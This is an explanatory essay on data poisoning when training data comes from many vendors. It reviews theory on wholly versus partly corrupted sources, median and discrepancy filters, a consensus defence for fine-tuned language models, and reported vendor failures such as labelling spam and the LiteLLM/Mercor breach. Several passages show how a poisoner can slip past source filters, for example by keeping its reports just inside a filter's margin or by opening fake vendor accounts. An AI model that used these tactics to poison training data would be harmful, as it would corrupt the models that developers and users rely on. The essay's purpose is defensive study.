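# Whether the assumption of wholly honest or wholly corrupted sources fits partially compromised data vendors

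## The assumption that a data source is entirely honest or entirely corrupted

In a data poisoning attack, someone inserts or alters training examples to make the finished machine-learning model err more often or make a particular mistake. A developer who buys data from many outside vendors runs this risk with each of them. Since about 2016, researchers in learning theory have studied how much a learner can still get right when some of its suppliers are hostile. Much of this work makes the simplifying assumption that each supplier is either entirely honest or entirely controlled by the attacker. That assumption may not fit commercial data vendors, which have staff, subcontractors and outside sources of their own.

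Consider a buyer with 20 vendors. Each vendor delivers 10,000 items and employs 100 annotators, who produce 100 items apiece, so the buyer ends up with 200,000 items from 2,000 people. (Buying from many vendors is normal enough. The Information reports that some AI labs, Anthropic among them, have tried lots of data-labelling startups, and that individual teams often strike their own contracts.)

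Suppose the buyer learns that 10% of the data is bad. All the data from two vendors could be bad, or ten annotators at every vendor could be bad, so that each delivery contains 1,000 bad items among 9,000 good ones. There are 20,000 bad items either way.

What the buyer sees, though, depends heavily on how the attacker's annotators are distributed. Suppose the items are graded answers, honest annotators pass 60% of them, and the attacker wants to raise the pass rate. If the attacker controls every annotator at two of the twenty vendors and passes everything those vendors handle, the pooled pass rate rises to 64%. Eighteen vendors report close to 60% and two report 100%, so a buyer who compares them can tell which two to investigate. If the attacker instead controls ten annotators at every vendor, the pooled rate is again 64%, but all twenty vendors report about 64% and none stands out.

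### Terms and notation

An item is one training example, such as a document, a labelled image or a graded answer. A source, or vendor, is a party that delivers a set of items under one name. Theory papers usually call this set a batch. The attacker is whoever controls the bad items, and one attacker may coordinate many sources. The target distribution is the mix of items that the buyer wants to learn from.

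| Symbol | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of vendors | 20 |
| m | Number of items from each vendor | 10,000 |
| ε | Fraction of vendors wholly under the attacker's control | 0.1 if two vendors are bad throughout |
| α | Share of a vendor's items affected, where only some are | 0.1 if ten of its 100 annotators are bad |
| η | Largest distance of an honest vendor's distribution from the target distribution | 0.03 if the strictest honest vendor passes 57% of answers, not 60%, and no other honest vendor is further off |

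The distance in the last row is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. The target has 60% passes and 40% fails, and the strict vendor has 57% and 43%. They differ by 0.03 on each outcome, so the distance is 0.03. Half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes gives the same answer. A vendor that passes everything is at distance 0.4 from the target. When there are many outcomes, an event can be any group of them, so many small differences in the same direction add up.

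η describes ordinary differences that nobody chose. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that serve different patient populations. α counts items that somebody may have picked for their effect. The two are easy to confuse because an attacker who replaces 3% of a vendor's items can shift that vendor's observed pass rate by up to three points, as strict grading did above.

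### Where the assumption came from

Qiao and Valiant (2017) gave the assumption its usual form in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. Their motivating example involved millions of phone users, not data vendors. The learner wants to know which words people meant when they typed a given misspelling. No single phone holds enough data, so the learner has to pool data from many phones, which differ for innocent reasons such as the width of their users' fingers. A small fraction of the phones might also belong to people who want to embarrass the learner, as sabotage or as a publicity stunt. Qiao and Valiant point to the "Google bombing" that had made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure" in 2006.

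In Qiao and Valiant's model, at least a 1 − ε fraction of the sources draw every item independently from a distribution within η of the target. They assume nothing about the remaining sources. The attacker may read the honest sources' data first and tailor the bad batches to it.

Slightly earlier, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) applied a version of this assumption to crowd workers in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. They split raters into an unknown reliable set, whose judgements agree with the manager's on average, and the rest, who may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The reliable raters can be a minority, as long as the manager personally rates a few items.

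Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, extended the idea from estimating distributions to training predictors. In their setting, several parties pool their data for one learning task, but hackers have compromised some of them. The attacker is any function that takes all N original datasets and returns N datasets, some of which must be unchanged. A "fixed-set" attacker can corrupt only sources determined in advance, such as the vendors that had weak passwords. A "flexible-set" attacker sees everyone's data before choosing which sources to take over. This is worse for the learner, because removing a well-chosen group of honest sources is enough to bias the remaining data.

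Several papers divide sources into honest and corrupted in the same way, but with different notation. Qiao and Valiant write k for the m used here and m for N, Konstantinov and colleagues write α for ε, and *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) uses β for ε. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026) still make this division in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, where they prove that their method tolerates a fraction of "fully corrupted user batches". They treat each batch as one person's data, such as the data on that person's device.

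### Why theorists use it

The attacker can do anything with the corrupted sources, including coordinate them and tailor the attack to the learning algorithm. Theorists therefore don't have to guess what attackers will think of, and such guesses have often been wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports this problem with defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters at prediction time. Researchers published defences that they had tested against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke them.

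The boundary between honest and corrupted sources also helps the learner. According to a classic result that Konstantinov and colleagues cite, an attacker who can corrupt a fixed fraction of the items in a single dataset can keep any learner from reaching the best achievable error, however much data arrives. They proved that if the attacker can corrupt only whole sources, and fewer than half of them, a learner can get as close to the best error as it likes, provided each source sends enough items. This advantage comes from knowing which items arrived together, since they also proved that a learner who first merges all the sources fails against the same attacker. According to Kamath and colleagues, the attacker's changes have to respect the batch structure, and changing what whole batches look like takes far more corruption than slightly altering a pool of individual items.

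The assumption is correct for some sources, such as fake accounts, which are entirely corrupted. In *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), a server collects statistics from user accounts, and an attacker can buy fake ones on an underground market.

### How real vendors depart from it

Unlike a bought account, a vendor with 100 annotators can supply some bad items while the rest are fine. If one annotator takes a bribe and poisons 100 of the vendor's 10,000 items, the share of bad items, α, is 0.01. NIST defines control over training data by item, as inserting or modifying samples in a subset of the data, and does not mention who supplied them. A vendor's data can also be partly bad without anyone there being dishonest. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, 2026) allows an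 α share of bad items inside every otherwise good batch, in addition to the ε fraction of wholly bad users, because honest users may hold data partly compromised by sensor errors or local interference.

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, treat whole-source and item-level corruption as special cases of one attack. Their attacker reaches some fraction of the data providers and can move each one's data only a distance α from what it would honestly have sent. Setting α to 1 gives whole-source corruption, and letting the attacker into every provider gives ordinary item poisoning. They suggest that an attacker might stop short of full control to avoid suspicion or because it could get only partial control. They also proved that if a learning procedure has some error to begin with, an attacker can always raise the chance of a bad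 model by an amount at least proportional to α times the fraction of providers reached. In the running example, that product is 0.1 whether two vendors are wholly bad, ten are one-fifth bad or all twenty are one-tenth bad. Because the result gives only a minimum for the damage, the three cases may still differ in how dangerous they are, and the pass-rate example suggests that they do, at least for a buyer who compares vendors.

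One event can also compromise several vendors at once, such as a breach at a labelling platform that a dozen of them rent. This doesn't strictly contradict the assumption, since Qiao and Valiant's attacker may coordinate the bad sources freely, but it makes it hard to know what value of ε to plan for. The earlier papers treat ε as a cap on the fraction of bad sources. In *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026) assume that each source is wholly contaminated with probability ε, independently of the others. With ε at 0.1, the buyer expects two bad vendors out of 20, and the probability of ten or more is about seven in a million. If a single event with a 10% chance of happening would instead compromise all 20, the buyer still expects two bad vendors on average, but the probability of ten or more is one in ten.

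Finally, several vendors may take material from the same upstream source, such as a dataset, website, subcontractor or model. If someone poisons that source, every vendor that uses it delivers some bad items, so the vendors are partially corrupted by a common cause. Shared material causes trouble even without an attacker. The theory places few limits on what bad sources may contain, but it requires the items from good sources to be independent draws. If eight honest vendors all include the same 3,000 items from one public dataset, a buyer who relies on their agreement is partly counting one dataset eight times.

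### Whether it is a safe over-estimate

The theorems may still be useful to the buyer, even though the assumption surely isn't literally true of most vendors. If the assumption overestimates the attacker, a guarantee proved under it still holds, at least for the quantity it bounds (usually some kind of average error).

The assumption often overestimates the corruption. Suppose the bribed annotator works at vendor 7 and changes 100 of its 10,000 items. Konstantinov and colleagues let the attacker be any function of the data, so an attacker with full control of vendor 7 could change exactly those 100 items and leave the other 9,900 alone. The buyer can therefore count vendor 7 as wholly corrupted and apply the theorem. The guarantee is still valid, but it is looser than it might have been because the buyer has overestimated the corruption at vendor 7.

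Counting a vendor as corrupted if it has any bad items becomes a problem when those items are spread across many vendors. The guarantee of Konstantinov and colleagues needs more than half of the vendors to be clean, so with 20 vendors it holds with up to nine bad ones. One poisoned item at each of ten vendors exceeds that limit, even though ten items in 200,000 are only 0.005% of the data. (Qiao and Valiant proved their main recovery theorem for ε below 1/900, so on a literal reading it doesn't cover even one bad vendor out of 20, although they say that the constant has a little slack.) Ten bad items may well do no harm, but nobody can show that with a theorem about whole sources, because half the vendors would count as corrupted.

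When a common cause corrupts the vendors, the over-estimate fails for a different reason: there are more bad vendors than the buyer allowed for, even if each is no worse than assumed. Shared upstream data can void the guarantee even when the number of bad vendors is well under the limit, because the honest vendors are no longer independent.

Whether the assumption fits depends partly on what the buyer counts as a source. The mathematics doesn't require a source to be a company. If vendors pass on annotator IDs, the buyer could treat each annotator as a source, with N = 2,000 and m = 100. If every vendor has ten bad annotators, ε is then 0.1 instead of the 1 it would be when counting by vendor, and the set-up is much closer to Qiao and Valiant's example of phones. But each source is now a hundredth of the size, so the buyer has much less evidence to judge it by. The buyer also has to trust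 the IDs, and a vendor that is hostile as a whole could invent any number of annotators.

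## How comparing whole sources limits an attacker

The simplest case is a single proportion. Suppose the true share of answers that deserve a pass is 0.5, and the buyer has to estimate it from the 20 deliveries. The share reported by an honest vendor with 10,000 independent items has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.005, so about two thirds of honest vendors report between 0.495 and 0.505.

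An attacker now takes over two of the 20 vendors and has both pass everything. If the buyer pools all 200,000 items, the mean rises from 0.5 to (18 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 20 = 0.55. Sampling noise in that mean is only about 0.001, so the attacker causes nearly all of the 0.05 error, and larger deliveries from the same vendors would not reduce it.

The buyer could instead work out each vendor's share separately and take the median, the midpoint between the 10th and 11th lowest of the 20 shares. The two bad vendors sit at the top of the ranking, so the 10th and 11th lowest are both honest figures. They are each one place higher than the 9th and 10th, which would give the median of the 18 honest vendors alone. Honest shares crowd together near the middle, where one place is worth about 0.14 standard deviations, so the median shifts by about 0.0007 on average. Chance alone typically moves it by about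 0.0014. (With no attacker, the pooled mean would be slightly more accurate than the median, with noise of about 0.0011.)

Reporting 0.52 instead of 1 would work just as well for the attacker, since only the ranking matters. The attacker can do better by choosing its vendors after seeing everyone's data. If it replaces the two lowest honest shares with high ones, the median moves up two places, or about 0.0013. Both shifts are a fraction of the honest spread, 0.5/√m. For small ε, the first attack moves the median by roughly 0.6 × ε/√m. With a million items per vendor, that attack would move the median by 0.00007, while the pooled mean would still move by 0.05.

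| Vendors that pass everything, out of 20 | Shift of the pooled mean | Expected shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.225 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The protection ends abruptly at ten, because the median is then halfway between an honest share and a bad one.

A buyer who prefers averages can get much the same protection by first dropping vendors whose reports stand out. The buyer would then drop a bad vendor that reports 1. If two bad vendors report 0.51 to avoid being dropped, they move the pooled mean by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

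### Why a whole delivery is hard to imitate

For a single item, the total variation distance between a true pass rate of 0.50 and one of 0.51 is 0.01, so an attacker can make a pool of items from the first look like a pool from the second by changing 1% of the items. The same reasoning applies to distributions more complicated than pass and fail.

A delivery of 10,000 items contains about 5,000 passes at the first rate and 5,100 at the second, with a standard deviation of 50. The two averages are two standard deviations apart, so the distance between the distributions of whole deliveries is about 0.68. The attacker would have to replace about 68% of a collection of deliveries at the first rate to make it look like a collection at the second.

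Qiao and Valiant proved that any two distributions a distance γ apart on a single item are at least γ√m/15 apart on a delivery of m items, as long as γ is below 1/(15√m). An attacker with a fraction ε of the vendors can disguise a difference of about ε between whole deliveries, so the underlying distributions can differ by only about ε/√m.

### The best achievable error

The main theorem uses this to learn a distribution over a fixed list of outcomes. For any group of outcomes, the learner counts how many of each vendor's items fall in the group and draws a histogram of the counts across vendors. Honest counts behave like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin, and the attacker can distort the histogram by at most ε. The learner finds a narrow range of coin biases that fits the histogram to within 2ε and takes the middle of the range as its estimate of the group's probability. It repeats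 this for every group, then picks one distribution that agrees with all the estimates.

The error is of order η + ε/√m. Qiao and Valiant also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. However many vendors there are, no algorithm can get the error below 2η + ε/√(2m) more than half the time. They measure error as the sum of absolute differences over all outcomes, which is twice the total variation distance, so the limit in total variation is η + ε/(2√(2m)). *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* uses this form.

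The proof of this limit uses two situations that no learner can tell apart. With two bad vendors in 20, 10,000 items from each vendor and no differences between honest vendors, the true pass rate is 0.49965 in one situation and 0.50035 in the other. The distributions of whole honest deliveries in the two situations differ by at most 0.1 in total variation, which is small enough for the attacker to hide. In each situation, the attacker's vendors send the kinds of delivery that would be more common in the other, in proportions that make the overall mix identical. Whatever the learner answers, it is off by at least 0.00035 in one of the two situations. An honest vendor could have sent any of the bad deliveries in this attack.

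η enters because honest vendors might all lean the same way, and no amount of comparison can correct that. With η at 0.03, as in the running example, the limit is 0.03 from honest differences plus 0.00035 from the attacker. At least for average error, a buyer of large deliveries probably has more to fear from vendors that read the instructions differently than from two hostile ones.

The method also needs on the order of (support size + m)/ε² vendors, where the support size is the number of possible outcomes and m is the number of items each vendor sends. For pass/fail data with m at 10,000 and ε at 0.1, that is about a million vendors before the theorem's unstated constant, and the buyer has 20. With ε below 1/900, as the proof requires, it is more than eight billion. The proof gives a total variation error of up to 6η + 120ε/√m. Ignoring vendor boundaries gives an error of at most about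 ε when honest vendors agree and data is plentiful, so the proven bound is an improvement only if each vendor sends more than 14,400 items.

### Faster methods that need fewer vendors

Qiao and Valiant's method must also check every group of outcomes, and 20 outcomes already have about a million groups. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and doesn't need more vendors as deliveries grow. It needs on the order of (support size)/(ε² log(1/ε)) vendors, or about 87 in the pass-or-fail example, again before a constant factor. It works for any ε below one half, although the paper's analysis stops at 0.4. In exchange, its error is larger by a factor of √log(1/ε), or about 1.5 when ε is 0.1.

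The algorithm removes vendors whose data stand out. For a given group of outcomes, it takes the median of the vendors' shares and gives each vendor a corruption score, which is zero if the vendor's share is within a set margin of the median and the squared distance from the median otherwise. If the total score is too high, the algorithm deletes vendors at random, with high scorers more likely to be deleted, until the total is low enough. Under the conditions of the proof, each deletion removes a corrupted vendor with probability at least 0.95.

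With 20 vendors supplying 10,000 items each and ε = 0.1, the margin is about 0.068 and the permitted total score is about 0.02. The two vendors that pass everything are 0.5 from the median, so each scores 0.25. An honest vendor would have to be 13 standard deviations from the median to score above zero, so the algorithm deletes only those two and stops. But if the two vendors reported 0.56 instead, they would fall within the margin and the algorithm would keep them. They would then move the pooled mean by 0.006, several times more than they could move the median.

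The proven guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. With its constant of 100, it limits the total variation error only to about 0.076 for these values of m and ε, even when there are enough vendors. Pooling all the data produced an error of 0.05 in the opening example and can't produce one much larger than 0.1 in any example. In simulations with up to 49% of batches bad, though, Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm ran in a fraction of a second and did nearly as well as a learner given the identities of the bad batches, so the large constants seem to come from the proof rather than the method.

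Learners may be unable to avoid the extra logarithmic factor. Kamath and colleagues proved that statistical-query algorithms, a broad class that learns only from approximate averages over the data, can't remove it with resources bounded by a fixed polynomial. Their own polynomial-time method has the same factor.

Another difficulty arises when each item carries d measurements and the buyer wants the average of each. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that for bell-shaped data no algorithm can guarantee an error below order ε/√m + √(d/(Nm)), measured as straight-line distance. The obvious approach is to take a separate median for each measurement. Each median is off by about ε/√m, and the d errors combine to about ε√(d/m).

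Tian and colleagues proved that several popular methods have this extra √d in the worst case, including those that pull every source's estimate towards a shared centre and those that score sources as outliers. With 100 measurements, the attacker does ten times the damage. With 10,000 measurements and 10,000 items per vendor, the error is of order ε again, which cancels the advantage of large deliveries. Their own method filters sources jointly across all measurements and removes the √d up to logarithmic factors.

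### A filter for a few large vendors

None of these guarantees is much use to a buyer with 20 vendors, but Jain and Orlitsky mention a simple rule for very small numbers of sources. If one of three sources is bad, the buyer averages the two that are closest together. A bad source can get into that pair only by being at least as close to an honest source as the two honest ones are to each other, so the result is about as accurate as data from one honest source.

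Konstantinov and colleagues designed a filter for a fixed and possibly small number of sources. It compares two datasets by their discrepancy, which is the largest difference between any candidate predictor's average error on one and its average error on the other. If the discrepancy is small, every candidate performs about equally well on both datasets, so training on one instead of the other makes little difference.

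The buyer follows three steps:

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of vendors.
2. Trust a vendor if its discrepancy to at least half of the others is below a threshold. The threshold comes from the largest difference that chance should produce between honest vendors.
3. Train on the combined data of the trusted vendors in the ordinary way.

If at most nine of 20 vendors are bad, every honest vendor has at least ten other honest vendors to match and passes the test. A bad vendor has at most eight other bad vendors to match, so it can pass only if it is also close to some honest ones. Evaluating any candidate on its data then gives nearly the same result as evaluating it on honest data. The filter may well accept bad vendors, but only ones that have little effect on average error.

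Suppose the buyer is choosing among 1,000 candidate graders and wants 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, each candidate's measured error rate on an honest vendor's data should be within 0.027 of its true value, so the threshold for the difference between two vendors is about 0.053. If the true pass rate is 60%, a candidate that passes everything has an error rate of 0.4 on honest data and 0 on data from a vendor that labels everything a pass. The discrepancy is therefore at least 0.4, which is above the threshold, and the buyer drops that vendor.

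With the same numbers and two bad vendors, the theorem guarantees that the chosen grader's error rate is at most 2.7 percentage points above the best candidate's. For a buyer with data from only one vendor, even one certain to be honest, the same inequality gives a bound of 4.6 points. For a buyer who merges all 20 deliveries, the bound is more than 11 points. So the filter is useful with 20 vendors, at least when the list of candidates is short.

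In general, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error is of order

1/√((1 − ε)Nm) + ε/√m.

The first term is the ordinary error from learning on all the honest data, and the second is the attacker's contribution. In the running example they are about 0.0024 and 0.001, compared with 0.01 for a single vendor. The filter doesn't require a value for ε, so using it doesn't worsen the rate if every vendor is honest.

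This rate holds against a fixed-set attacker. Against a flexible-set attacker, who sees the data before choosing vendors, Konstantinov and colleagues could only prove a second term of order ε^(1/4)/√m, which is more than five times larger at ε = 0.1. They believe the fourth root is an artefact of their proof. The attacker's flexibility makes little difference in the example of the 1,000 graders, where the proof must cover all 190 ways of choosing two vendors out of 20. This loosens the guarantee from 2.7 points to 3.0.

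### What merging the data gives up

Many buyers merge all their data before training. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any learner that does this, there is a task on which an attacker can cause errors even though some candidate predictor performs it perfectly. By corrupting a fixed set of vendors that makes up a fraction ε of the total, the attacker can push the learner's error above ε/(8(1 − ε)) with probability greater than 1/20. With two bad vendors in 20, this bound is about 1.4%, and more data does not lower it.

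The proof uses a task with only two kinds of input, one common and one rare. With ε at 0.1, the rare kind makes up about 5.6% of the data, so the 18 honest vendors supply roughly 10,000 examples of it, all correctly labelled. The two bad vendors include the same number of rare examples among their 20,000 items, all labelled wrongly. The merged data then contains equal numbers of right and wrong labels for the rare input, so the learner can only guess its label.

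The attack is easy to spot when each vendor's data is kept separate. Eighteen vendors each have about 556 rare examples with one label, while two each have about 5,000 with the opposite label.

### The error that more vendors cannot remove

Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed ε, an attacker can force an error above ε/(8m) with probability above 1/20, however many sources there are. This applies to any set of candidate predictors in which two agree on one input and disagree on another, which covers practically every case of interest.

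This time the rare input is much rarer, about one item in 200,000 with ε at 0.1 and m at 10,000. Perhaps one honest vendor in 20 has an example. The attacker copies that vendor's entire delivery into one of its own and reverses that item's label. The buyer receives two deliveries that differ only in one label and can't tell which is the original. Adding vendors doesn't help if ε stays the same, because the attacker then controls proportionally more of them. Larger deliveries do help, because an input must then be rarer to appear at so few vendors.

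The floor here is about one error in 800,000, which hardly affects average accuracy. At this size, it is about 800 times smaller than the ε/√m in the filter's guarantee. The lower bounds of order ε/√m from Qiao and Valiant and from Yin and colleagues are for particular estimation problems. For predictors in general, the best possible rate could lie anywhere between the floor and ε/√m.

### From the theorem to working methods

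Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), two of whom helped design the filter, describe it in *FLEA* as mostly of theoretical interest. It removes a vendor only when manipulation is certain, and that certainty is hard to reach with realistic amounts of data. Their version ranks the sources instead of applying a fixed threshold. It scores each source based on its distances to the others, and the buyer keeps a set proportion of sources with the lowest scores. They also compare how fairly candidate predictors would treat different groups of people.

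Discrepancy was kept as one of the measures because total variation distance is hard to estimate from samples. If two honest vendors each collect 10,000 documents from the web and no document appears in both sets, the measured total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. Discrepancy avoids this problem only when the candidate predictors are simple. A large neural network can memorise one vendor's 10,000 documents and fail on another's, so if the candidates include such networks, even two honest vendors could be far apart. The buyer would then have to set the threshold so loose that they would not drop any vendor.

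In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) compare what language models learn from each source. They fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each vendor's data. The copies then write new training answers together, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest version, each token's score is the lowest probability that any copy gives it, so one vendor's data alone can't make an unusual phrase likely. A fresh model then trains on the new answers.

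Averaging the copies isn't enough, because if one of two copies doubles a token's probability, the average still rises by half. In one experiment, two datasets both taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught a different unwanted opening word. The method kept the jokes and suppressed the opening words. In another experiment, it reduced unsafe medical advice and preserved the model's ability to classify requests. These results are encouraging, but they come with no guarantee like ε/√m. Taking the lowest probability also means that one hostile vendor among 20 could block something useful that the other 19 teach. Narang and colleagues offer a quorum rule for behaviour that only some sources teach.

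### The premises

The ε/√m guarantees depend on three premises, some of which the methods can relax a little.

- **The attacker controls fewer than half of the sources.** Otherwise the bad sources can present a consistent false picture that is as well supported as the true one. Iofinova and colleagues call this case impossible to solve in general, though a trusted dataset can get round it. Vendors with only a few bad items count towards the limit too.

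- **Honest sources draw their items independently from one distribution.** Qiao and Valiant's result tolerates differences of up to η between honest vendors, but each vendor's own items must still be independent. Annotators make this doubtful. If a vendor's 100 annotators vary in leniency with a standard deviation of five percentage points, its overall pass rate has a standard deviation of about 0.007 instead of 0.005. Its 10,000 items are then worth only about 5,000 independent ones, and a threshold based on 10,000 may be too strict for honest vendors.

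- **The buyer knows which source each item came from.** Once deliveries lose their labels in a shared folder, the merging theorem applies. The names must also correspond to separate parties. If one of the 20 vendors is hostile and opens 19 more accounts, it holds 20 of the 39 names, and the methods above will treat the honest vendors as the outliers.

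## What recorded failures at data vendors looked like

The theorems assume that each source is either wholly good or wholly bad. In most of the failures that journalists and companies have documented since 2023, the compromised part was instead a single worker, some of a worker's items, or everyone who had installed the same software. Most of the bad items came from people who wanted to be paid for little effort, and the biggest break-in was a theft of data. There is very little evidence of deliberate poisoning.

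### Workers who submitted junk

Scale AI, one of the largest data-labelling companies, ran a programme called Bulba Experts, in which specialists were meant to help train Google's AI systems. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, recounts what Inc Magazine found after obtaining internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024. Contributors flooded the programme with spam, which Scale's documents defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The spammers were independent contractors on Remotasks and Outlier, two platforms that Scale owns. A former queue manager told Inc that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees customers asked for, and that there weren't enough people to track down the spammers. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some who were caught came back through a VPN, which hides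 a user's location.

The bad data here came from particular workers, and sometimes from groups of them. The same manager recalled that the team in charge of assignments once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, where they spammed all of the tasks. If that team handled a project of its own, the project's data could have been mostly junk while other Scale projects were fine. A customer who compared Scale's overall averages with those of other vendors would have seen the good and bad projects averaged together.

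Scale's spokesperson told Inc that the story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Landymore gives no figure for how much spam reached Google. The documents are good evidence that spam entered Scale's queues but much weaker evidence that it entered Google's models.

This matters because a count of spammers says little about α, the share of a vendor's items that are bad. Suppose ten of a vendor's 100 annotators are spammers:

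| What happens | Share of delivered items that are bad |
|---|---|
| Spammers work at normal speed and nobody reviews their work | 10% |
| Spammers work at normal speed and reviewers remove 90% of the spam | 1.1% |
| Spammers work five times as fast as their colleagues and nobody reviews their work | 36% |

The last case isn't far-fetched, since gibberish takes little time to write.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that employers had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI training projects for handing in AI-generated work. These projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor told Cox that people used AI "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, employers had caught "tons". Cox mentions AI-training companies but names only Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data and employed two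 of the contractors Cox interviewed. Mercor's spokesperson said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that the company immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

One dismissed contractor admitted using AI for "a little boost", which sounds as if they used it for some answers and not others. If so, a buyer who treated every annotator as a separate source would still have partially corrupted sources.

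Whether these items count as bad is also debatable. An AI-written answer may be correct, and a comparison of pass rates might show nothing odd. The customer mainly loses the independent human judgement it paid for, and if workers at several vendors use the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Nobody has a reliable way to count such items. According to Cox, reviewers on the OpenAI work have written instructions not to use AI-detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. Scale had advised its own supervisors to use one such tool, ZeroGPT. The reviewers on the OpenAI work look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They could probably miss a worker who waits a while and edits the chatbot's answer, and they might flag an honest worker who likes dashes. Even a full list of dismissals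 would therefore give only a rough idea of how many workers used AI.

### Accounts that change hands

Comparing annotators instead of vendors works only if each annotator ID corresponds to one person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market that undermines this assumption. Sellers on Facebook and WhatsApp offered worker accounts for Outlier and similar companies, including CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific.

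The trade exists because pay depends on the worker's country. Someone in Kenya can earn far more through a Spanish account than through a Kenyan one. Some workers buy an account, and others use a European's or American's account and split the wage with its owner. To get past location checks, they route their traffic through a residential proxy, which makes it appear to come from a home in the account's country.

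The reporters tested the market in three ways:

- Under a Spanish alias, they let a man with a Kenyan phone number start registering an Outlier account in their name. They stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. The man said that he got ten such accounts a day ready for work.
- They tried to buy an account and paid $100 in two instalments. The seller demanded another $50 and never handed it over.
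- Under a Romanian alias, they offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer with them. One sent images as proof of having worked on an Italian account, and another claimed to run a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of its accounts.

The reporters found many people offering to trade accounts, but they never completed a purchase, and the numbers come from the traders. When they asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work, it didn't answer directly. Its spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

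The investigation does not show that these workers produced bad data. One of them told the reporters that workers kept their accounts by submitting good work, because poor work led to suspensions. The danger is that a buyer would miscount its sources. If the 40 blocked accounts had all been at one vendor in the running example, a single team would have supplied 40 of that vendor's 100 annotators, and a method that compares annotators would have counted the team 40 times. Since the market covers several companies, one team could also work for several vendors at once. A buyer could also count several people as one. AlgorithmWatch notes that family members in online gig work sometimes share an account, so one ID can cover both careful and careless people.

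### Break-ins that spread through a shared tool

LiteLLM is a free software library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI models. In March 2026 it became the route into Mercor:

1. A hacking group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system used.
2. The attackers apparently obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's publishing credentials this way. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of the library to PyPI, the public repository for Python software.
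3. The malicious versions searched the computers that installed them for passwords, cloud keys and database credentials, and sent what they found to the attackers.
4. Mercor was among the companies affected. An intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data.

The first three steps come mainly from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), and the last from Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to people whose personal information the intruder took. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions after about 40 minutes, but that didn't cancel any credentials they had already stolen, and the intruder still had access to Mercor six days later.

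Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The security firm CloudSEK later estimated that the attack exposed about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. It cautioned that it had reconstructed who was exposed and that the figures needed independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). LiteLLM users were not exposed if they ran its official Docker image, a ready-made package with fixed software versions, or if they didn't install or upgrade the library that day.

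The extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, and Mercor did not respond to Nolan's specific questions about the claim. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. A class action alleged that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. The AI companies worried most that the breach had revealed how they select and label their training data.

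In June, after completing its investigation, Mercor (2026) said the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers run their projects on their own platforms. It added that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in the previous few months.

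All of this concerns copying. Mercor did not say in the June announcement or the letter whether anyone had altered training data, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. But a stolen database password may let its holder change records as well as read them, depending on the account's permissions. If an intruder at Mercor had wanted to poison data, the items on Mercor's own systems would have been easier to reach than those on customers' platforms. Corrupted and honest data would then have come from the same vendor, and a customer's risk would have depended on where its items were stored.

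LiteLLM was compromised again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a master key that the company accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and removed the file, but nobody revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to steal an access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, where it keeps its code, and then took the tokens of two engineers.

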